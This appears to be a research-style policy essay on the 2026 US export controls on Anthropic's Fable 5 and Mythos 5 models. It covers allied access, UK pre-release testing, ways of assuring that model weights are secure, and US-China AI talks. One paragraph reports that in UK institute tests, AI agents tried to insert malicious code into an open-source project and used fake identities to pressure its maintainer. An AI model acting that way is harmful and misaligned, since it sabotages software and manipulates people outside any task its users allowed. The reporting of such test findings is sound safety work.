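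The administration and Anthropic had also been quarrelling for months. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. That history may have made the order harsher, but it can't fully explain the administration's policy, because within two weeks officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

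The available law may explain why the order singled out foreigners. The June executive order on AI was voluntary and deliberately avoided a licensing system, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Export controls were already binding, but they work by restricting what foreigners may receive. In the 16 June debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords defended Washington by saying that American officials had used the legislation available to them. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards was as useful to a criminal in the United States as to one abroad, so the order's focus on foreigners is weak evidence of what Washington thought of its allies.

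The order resembled NOFORN in form, which also excludes foreigners who live in the United States. But NOFORN normally protects something that few people have seen, whereas Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. Access to a model is also easier to withdraw than a secret. Anthropic ended access in an evening, and its customers did not have the weights, though they kept whatever they had already learned from the model, including any software weaknesses it had found for them.

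### Allies ask for an exemption

Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, complained that the cut-off had come "by a decision taken in another country" (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). He wanted Britain to build more AI capability of its own.

Washington refused to exempt Britain from the Anthropic AI ban. A source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The New York Post reported that no G7 country would get one and quoted an administration official who called the idea "completely illogical". The blog Awesome Capital reposted the article as *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). These sources were anonymous, but DW,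 the German broadcaster, also reported the refusal.

The official had a point if the problem was the model's safeguards, since they were no stronger in Britain than anywhere else. The Telegraph reported, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeated, that administration officials had also indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for the whole world than for Britain alone. They lifted them worldwide two weeks later. The refusal is harder to defend if the worry was who might misuse the model. The American government has decades of experience in judging how well British agencies protect sensitive material, and it could have restored access for a few of them first.

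Leaders discussed allies' access to the most capable models at the G7 summit in Évian, France. According to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, an agreement would have let G7 countries use advanced models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies". At the summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

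A G7 exemption would have covered a different set of allies from the Five Eyes. The two groups share only the United States, Britain and Canada. The G7 also includes France, Germany, Italy and Japan, but not Australia or New Zealand. France would have regained access before Australia, although Australia usually comes before France for American signals intelligence.

Critics thought the order damaged alliances. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* compares it with the handling of the Snowden leaks and argues that it "brands allies as adversaries". As written, the order treated a GCHQ analyst the same way as an engineer in the Chinese army. More than 170 technology executives warned instead, in an open letter, that the curbs took the strongest tools away from people who defend computer networks.

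On 22 June, ten days after the order, the Five Eyes' cyber agencies issued a joint warning about AI. They expected the most capable models to transform attack and defence, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The three-page statement offered few details and mostly repeated standard advice, such as fixing faulty software quickly, according to Daily Maverick's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026). It also urged defenders to use AI to find their weaknesses sooner, although officials in four of the five countries were barred at the time from the model that Anthropic considered the best in the world at finding them.

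The warning suggests that the five governments' cyber agencies still worked closely on AI and could agree on how urgent the danger was. It is weak evidence that the five countries had their own tier of access to models, because the agencies could advise companies to update their software without having access to Mythos 5. They may have shared more detailed assessments in private.

### Access returns, one organisation at a time

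On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved this after two weeks of negotiations, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes the recipients as some "trusted" US firms.

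The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that in return Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter against the method described in Amazon's report.

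| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | None | Approved US organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations at first, with others to follow |

The last row matters most for allies. The export controls on Mythos 5 had ended after less than three weeks, so a British bank needed no American licence to use it. But an informal restriction remained, as Anthropic was still working with the government on when to admit more Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), published on 2 July, reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models and now judged allies by how they could help America win the AI race.

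The administration had begun making informal requests before the controls ended. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

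Several offices shared this control. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) went in August to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce and the national cyber director. An ally that wanted access for one of its agencies might have had to persuade several of them, with no published procedure to follow.

That month the administration was finalising a security review for models before their release. It would cover only closed models, whose weights aren't public, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). A government can't keep a list of permitted users for a model that anyone can download. It was unclear whether the White House would publish the details of the review. By September organisations on the left and the right were asking for the release of the White House's AI security framework,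 according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). By contrast, American intelligence markings follow written rules that allies can read even without access to the marked documents.

Two security company specialists quoted in IT Pro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* disagreed about whether a narrow release made sense. Mike Britton of Abnormal AI called the rollout of Mythos 5 to vetted American organisations "the right model", because it kept the tool with people who fix weaknesses. Andrew Bloster of Black Duck thought the episode had made security chiefs around the world wary of depending on a service that could be withdrawn overnight. Britton's argument supports vetting but not a nationality test, since a hospital network in Toronto can be vetted too.

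### What Britain's testers received

Testing a model before release is different from having it available for use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, studies what new models can do and how well their safeguards work. Developers give it models voluntarily, often before release, and its testers may see a version with fewer safeguards than customers get. This testing doesn't give British companies or hospitals access to the model.

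AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in the spring and published its results in April. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. A British minister told the Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to do so. A few days after the release, Washington barred all foreigners from using the two models.

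The AI Security Institute (AISI) was working with Mythos 5 again by late July. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AISI tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that weren't on sale. During the tests, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who ran it. The results were useful to both developers and, presumably, to the American government.

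Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it and that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. Its announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the government to add domestic and international partners.

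The British government played down the loss and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to Anthropic's model. In the same month, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks.

| Model | AISI (Britain) | ENISA (European Union) |
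|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Before release in June, and again in late July | From September |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | No access when it began testing Mythos 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before public release | Not reported |

Britain received Mythos 5 about three months before the EU agency did, which was a considerable advantage because the model finds security flaws. Britain had no such advantage when Mythos 5.1 launched.

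Outsiders have trouble following any of this. In March Narayan told Parliament that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI may test, because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Ministers name models when they choose to, as they did in June, so AISI may well have tested others that nobody has mentioned. In September the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

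Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more such exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He thought any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regarded the exclusion as a loss for safety and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If he is right, American developers that leave AISI out lose the government tester with more capacity.

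Some wanted Britain to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth", and one peer had already proposed in June that AISI should be able to delay or prevent launches in Britain. Parliament could require a test before a model is sold there. But a developer might then skip the British market, and it could not legally comply if the US government put the model under export controls again.

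### The White House request and its reversal

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, in a story Business Standard also published, so there is good evidence that officials made the request.

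A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg described it as a change of policy. Both accounts may be partly right, since AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra before the public saw it but after American officials had finished with it.

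It is also unclear how many models Anthropic withheld. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two refusals to AISI within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1. The White House request could explain why Anthropic withheld that model, though Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

The request would have made Britain wait behind the United States rather than excluding it. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before release and the American review takes four weeks. AISI then has two weeks for its work instead of six. If the review takes all six weeks, AISI gets no time before release.

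The case for the queue is reasonable. A model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws will find them in American government systems, and officials want to fix those before anyone else has the model. In the disclosure rule B > pL + H, the loss L from a leak is highest on the first day and falls as officials fix the flaws. But Britain has the same worry about its own systems, and AISI's early results would help both countries decide what to fix.

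The arrangement seems to have lasted only a few weeks after it became public. On Sunday 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, according to bdnews24 (2026). The next day Narayan announced in London that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He attributed this to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. Neither account quotes an American official confirming the change, so the evidence for the reversal comes mainly from the British government.

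Asked about the agreement by Bloomberg, Narayan didn't claim that it would last, and said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

### Is there a Five Eyes tier for models?

In a Five Eyes tier, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would receive the same models on the same conditions, and before other allies. Little that happened in 2026 fits this description. The June order barred all four along with everyone else. Australian security agencies lost access, and so did Australians working on AI in the United States, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. The first approvals to restore Mythos 5 went only to American organisations, as did Mythos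 5.1 at launch.

The reports of October's reversal mention only Britain. If the change does not extend to the others, it resembles the smaller tier that the United States and Britain have formed within the Five Eyes since 1946, but with much weaker promises behind it. Britain has rights under the UKUSA agreement, whereas AISI has no known right to any model, and a request from one White House office was apparently enough to stop new models from reaching it.

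Another difference is that intelligence is released to a country, while access to Mythos 5 goes to a named organisation. The British government receives a report marked REL TO USA, GBR and decides which of its own cleared staff need to read it. But AISI can't pass Mythos 5 on to a hospital or a bank, and the British government can't choose which British companies join Glasswing. Two organisations in the same country can therefore have completely different access, so it makes little sense to describe Britain as a whole as having or lacking it.

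Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who works on AI regulation, argued in November that Washington should give priority to its Five Eyes partners, especially Australia and Britain. She thought withholding Mythos from them had been wrong. Her proposal would create something close to an intelligence tier, which suggests that one did not already exist. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, welcomed the idea but understood why American companies and officials were cautious with such powerful tools.

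Britain's better treatment may be due more to AISI's skill than to the intelligence alliance. The institute had tested models for leading developers before the White House took an interest in who received them, and it gives those developers useful results. Australia recently announced its own AI safety institute, whose access to models may help show which matters more. The alliance probably matters a good deal if the new institute receives unreleased American models before it has much expertise, while skill probably matters more if experienced testers in Japan or France get them first.

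## Who would be shown that an AI developer is secure

Britain's AISI tests what new models can do, but those tests don't show whether anyone could steal the models. A government that wants to know how well Anthropic or OpenAI guards its weights needs different evidence, and no alliance has published rules on who may have it.

### Assurance in the opposite direction

Before Switzerland receives a NATO study, it has to assure NATO that the study will be safe, and NATO can withhold the study until it is satisfied.

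With AI models, the assurance goes in the opposite direction, from the developer's home country to its allies. Thieves could copy the weights of an American model and use it to attack Danish hospitals, even though Denmark never held the weights. Denmark would therefore want the United States to convince it beforehand that such a theft is unlikely.

Denmark is in a weaker position than a state that owns a secret, because it has nothing to withhold if the Americans give a vague answer. It could restrict sales of the developer's products, but that would not stop a thief in another country.

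The US government is also an intermediary between Denmark and the developer. American officials have to learn how secure a private company is, decide whether they believe what they learn, and then persuade the Danish government. Defence contracting is a partial precedent. Governments routinely confirm to allies that a company on their territory is cleared to hold classified documents, and the ally normally gets the conclusion without the inspection file.

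The audit file is difficult to share. If an auditor finds that nobody watches the network at one data centre on Sundays, the finding would help Denmark judge the risk, but it would help a thief more. The host state therefore has good reason to share only conclusions, which recipients can rely on only as far as they trust whoever reached them.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance a foreign government gives to a developer being secure before it hears anything. An American auditor passes secure developers with probability s and insecure ones with probability f. After a pass, the government should put the chance at

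qs ÷ [qs + (1 − q)f]

In an invented example, Denmark and China both start out 50 per cent confident that a developer is secure, and both expect an auditor to pass 95 per cent of secure developers. If Denmark believes the auditor would also pass 10 per cent of insecure developers, a pass raises its confidence to about 90 per cent. If China suspects that the auditor would pass 80 per cent of them to please Washington, a pass raises its confidence to only about 54 per cent. To convince China, American officials would have to show it the underlying evidence. But China's intelligence services are also among the most likely to steal from the developer, so the United States may be able to show China less than any other state, even though China needs the most convincing.

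### RAND's five security levels

The shortest thing a host state could share is a single number. Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Securing AI Model Weights*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. Their scale runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
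|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies on a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

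Developers and regulators have since adopted the idea of defining security by the attackers it is meant to stop. In February 2025 Google DeepMind matched the security it recommended for its own models to RAND's levels. Anthropic tightened its protection of model weights in May 2025, under a policy in which it did not claim to stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, calls for developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

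These statements are still the developers' own claims unless an outsider checks them. They can also become outdated. RAND's figures describe teams of people, and a thief with a capable model may need fewer people, so a developer that met SL3 in 2024 might no longer meet it in 2026 even if its security hadn't changed.

A developer that admits to being at SL2 also tells criminal syndicates that it is worth attacking. Staying silent won't hide a low level for long, because if every developer at SL4 or above announces its level, people will assume that the rest are at SL3 or below.

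### Five kinds of evidence

A stated level is one of five things that a host state could show.

Audit results record whether a developer meets a written standard, such as vetting everyone who can enter the server room. An auditor can shorten the results to a pass or a fail. An attacker could use a full list of failures to break in until the developer has fixed them.

Test reports describe what happened when hired attackers tried to steal the weights. They are stronger evidence than an audit, because a skilled attacker can still break into a company that meets every requirement of a standard. Once the developer has fixed a weakness, the report on it is much safer to share, though it may still reveal how the company approaches security.

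Incident records list actual and attempted thefts. A foreign government would probably want these most urgently, because after a confirmed theft it should start preparing its hospitals and power companies. But sharing a record too early may tip off a thief whom the developer is still watching. An empty record also proves little, since the developer may have missed a break-in.

System designs show how the defences fit together, including which machines hold the weights and what stops a file from leaving. An expert could learn more from them than from any certificate. They also stay useful to an attacker for years, because a data centre is much harder to change than a password.

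None of this applies to a model whose developer publishes the weights, as many Chinese developers do. Nobody needs to steal those.

### A hypothetical set of tiers

The table below is an invented example of how the United States might share this evidence if it treated the evidence like classified information. No government is known to follow such a scheme.

| Evidence | Five Eyes | Other NATO members | Partner nations | Rivals |
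|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Audit results | Full findings | Summary | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |
| Test reports | Findings already fixed | Number of serious findings | No | No |
| Incident records | Thefts and serious attempts | Confirmed thefts | Confirmed thefts | No |
| System designs | Selected parts | No | No | No |

These tiers nest, since each group gets everything that the group to its right gets. It is hard to see them staying that way.

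Incident records would probably be the first exception to graduated trust, because the state that most needs a record is the one in danger. If criminals used a stolen American model against Chinese banks, Washington might want to tell Beijing within hours, to show that the United States was not behind the attack, while Portugal could wait. Need can also differ among close allies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites that included an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. That gave Australia a claim to the details of the intrusion that Canada did not have.

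System designs would be next. A developer that keeps a copy of its weights in the United Arab Emirates may need Emirati police to protect the building, which they can't do well without knowing its layout. A partner nation would then see part of a design that New Zealand would not.

Evidence also reaches one foreign authority independently of any alliance. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable models in Europe to protect them adequately and to report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, developers send reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office and should tell it about a theft of weights within five days. The AI Office may therefore know more about an American developer's security than the British government does. It has this access because of the size of the European market, which is Denmark's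 only source of leverage and one it shares with neutral Austria.

Arms control is an older example of a rival seeing more than an ally. Under New START, Russian inspectors could count warheads on American missiles, while Portugal, a NATO ally, had no such right. The United States admitted the inspectors because its agreement with Moscow depended on inspections.

Allies can also open their own channels to rivals. In November 2026 Australia and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, according to United Daily News' *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制* (in Chinese). It will cover governance, applications and *anquan*, which means both safety and security, so the talks may or may not include stolen weights. If China told Australia something in confidence about Chinese developers, originator control would normally stop Australia from passing it to the United States.

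The hypothetical tiers seem to fit audit results best, because the results are sensitive, can be cut down in stages, and don't concern one country much more than another.

### Through allies, or not at all

There are good practical reasons to expect evidence to follow existing alliances. Allied governments already have the vetted staff, secure computers and agreements needed to receive it. American officials know how to put a conclusion in the main text and the findings in an annex. Allies are also more likely to believe a short answer, so the United States would not have to reveal much.

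The Five Eyes have a further advantage because they share signals intelligence by default. If a foreign spy agency stole a model's weights, the clearest sign might be an intercepted message in which its officers discussed having them, and the five countries could share that message without a separate scheme for AI. For other evidence, the essay *Radical Optionality* recommends new channels for governments to securely share information about models' capabilities and risks. Allies could build these channels fastest, though the recommendation isn't limited to them.

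Events in 2026 count against this view. The US government refused even Britain an exemption from the June order on Anthropic's models, and later asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Both decisions concerned access to models, and a government could withhold a model but still share evidence that it is well guarded. But a White House that sees its lead in AI as a security asset may also want to keep secret how it protects that lead.

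The groups that the United States forms for AI also don't closely follow the old alliances. In November it signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked about it, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, 2026, in Chinese). Belonging to such a group for chips or minerals doesn't obviously entitle a country to see audit findings.

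A state could also decide to keep all the evidence to itself, because every government that holds a copy could leak it. If each recipient had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking an audit in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 28 per cent with 32 (1 − 0.99³²). The host state would gain very little from sharing, because a Danish official can't repair a faulty lock in California. Keeping the evidence would not remove the risk, since the 2023 leak of American briefing papers came from within the United States.

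Several American proposals would send evidence to the US government but don't mention foreign governments. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have developers file confidential reports with federal officials every quarter, and within four business days of a material change. The reports would cover how far developers have automated their own AI research and how well people oversee it. They would not cover how developers protect model weights, but the same arrangement could.

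An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence, argues for a public institution that would check every leading developer's claims. Without one, it warns, "private, unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes". It gives the June dispute over Fable 5's safeguards as an example. A government that can't settle such a question at home can give little assurance to a foreign government that asks.

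Keeping the detailed findings of a security assessment secret is easier to defend than keeping its conclusion secret. Denmark doesn't need to know which of a developer's defences is faulty, but it does need to know whether to expect criminals to have a powerful hacking tool next year. If the US government won't say, Danish officials will have to guess or send their own spies to find out. The host state also has an obvious motive to exaggerate how secure its companies are, and nobody abroad could check its claims.

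### Why a rival might have to be told

For anyone worried about a race, rivals are the most important audience for security assurance. Suppose the United States believes that its best model is six months ahead of China's and wants to spend three of those months testing it for dangers. It can do that and keep a lead only if nobody steals the weights in the meantime. If American officials think Chinese spies could take the weights at any time, they have less reason to wait, and Chinese officials who see the Americans hurrying will hurry too. An arrangement that included only allies would leave out China, whose behaviour drives the American decision about whether to wait.

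Former American officials have made a more self-interested case for talks on AI safety. They told the South China Morning Post that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a good reason for the United States to attend, but also for China to say little.

The argument about racing supports sharing some kinds of evidence more than others. To slow a race, each side mainly needs to know which models the other is training and when it will release them. Proof that American model weights are safe from theft would not make China less afraid of American AI, and might disappoint officials who had hoped to copy it. But if the two countries agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of model, each would have to care about the other's security, because a criminal who stole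 the model would not be bound by the agreement. Security assurance between rivals therefore makes most sense as part of a larger agreement.

The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two governments agreed to far less than that in late 2026.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

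The United States and China held one official round of talks on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks. Officials held the first in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, chaired it.

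Xi visited the White House later that month, and the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and reached two more understandings.

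| Agreed | Subject | Not yet public |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Calming serious incidents that involve AI | Which incidents count, what each side must tell the other, and when the channel opens |
| AI dialogue (September) | Risks and benefits | A full agenda |
| Military use (November) | A human takes part in any decision to launch a major operation | What counts as major, and how anyone would check |
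| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Not stated | Content, timing and application |

The incident channel is the easiest of these to mistake for security assurance. It would report incidents after they happened, whereas assurance is evidence, given in advance, that they probably won't happen. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the channel and the dialogue are separate commitments. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model would even count as an incident. If it did, Washington would in effect be admitting that American security had failed when it reported the theft.

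The government receiving a call also has to believe it. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents accidentally broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway". An official could say so by telephone, but the call wouldn't prove it.

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Those methods would not show how well anyone guards a model. But he had earlier mentioned runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Stolen weights are one way such groups could get those capabilities,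 so model security could come up in the dialogue.

Chinese expectations were similar. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (in Chinese), a post by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, drew on people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed three likely topics for November:

- a shared scale for grading AI risks, which would include a definition of a major one
- rules on reporting incidents, such as deadlines and what happens if a government doesn't report
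- a larger part for other countries in governing AI

The second topic would make the incident channel much more useful, since a duty to report within, say, two days gives a rival grounds to complain when no report comes. Protecting weights was not on the list. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (in Chinese), Gilad Abiri suggested also discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Those requirements could include securing the weights, and they might be easier to discuss than either country's actual defences because a common standard doesn't reveal what those defences are.

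It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (in Chinese) reported that the two governments had settled on 27 November, but it is the only source for that date. On 24 November, Abiri still described the meeting as a future event. The leaders themselves discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen before the deadline, but they had promised a dialogue between officials.

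The understanding on military use is known mainly from Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November. He added that the United States needed to keep its lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The understanding goes further than a statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

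### Checking without trust

If rivals won't believe each other's certificates, they could look for evidence that doesn't require trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) describes six largely independent ways for states to check whether others are following rules on large AI projects. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The aim is for a state to prove it is following a rule without exposing its models.

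Having six methods matters because a determined state could defeat some of them. If each method had an independent 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch about 95 per cent of violations (1 − 0.6⁶). If the state evaded the chips and the monitoring devices, the three methods that rely on people would still catch about 78 per cent (1 − 0.6³). The true figures would be lower if the methods could fail together, as they might where the security services control both the data centres and the staff.

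*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two examples of how such checks could work. Inspectors could visit a data centre and count the chips. They could also check what the chips had been doing by running some of the work again:

1. The developer keeps a record of every job, including the program, the data and the result.
2. Inspectors pick some of the jobs at random.
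3. They run those jobs again on equipment that both sides trust.
4. If a result doesn't match the record, the developer has to explain why.

If a developer declared 1,000 jobs and lied about 20, inspectors who repeated 100 of them would find at least one lie about 88 per cent of the time. They would still miss work on chips that the developer had never declared, so someone would also have to count the chips.

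Such checks are difficult because a state could put so much money into getting around them. The paper assumes it might spend billions of dollars, more than RAND assumed even for an SL5 attack. Brundage thinks states could "eventually" verify compliance, but lists research problems that need significant progress first. Governments can't yet buy a system like this, so it is a plan for later rather than an alternative to alliances in 2026.

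These proposals also check something different from what Denmark wanted to know. They show whether a developer is following rules about training and releasing models, but a developer could report every job honestly and still leave its model weights vulnerable to theft.

Some security measures might be checkable with an information barrier like the one used in warhead inspections. For example, a developer that keeps 2 terabytes of weights in a room could put a sealed meter on the only cable out. The meter would show a green light if less than 10 gigabytes left the room that week and a red one otherwise. At 10 gigabytes a week, a thief would need 200 weeks, nearly four years, to send out a full copy. From a green light, a foreign government would learn that bulk theft through the cable was very slow, but nothing about the model or the other defences. As in warhead inspections, the government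 would still need a reason to trust the device.

Neutral inspectors could examine more than a cable. The IAEA keeps its reviews of nuclear security confidential, but these inspectors would have to announce at least a pass or a fail, and both Washington and Beijing would have to believe it. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. That role could include such an inspection body, though China's foreign ministry has not proposed one. The inspectors would need to understand frontier AI security, and most people who do have worked for a developer or a government with a stake in the result.

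Even then, the meter would not detect an employee who walked out with a hidden drive. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to learn who can enter the room, who searches people as they leave, and when the guards change shifts.
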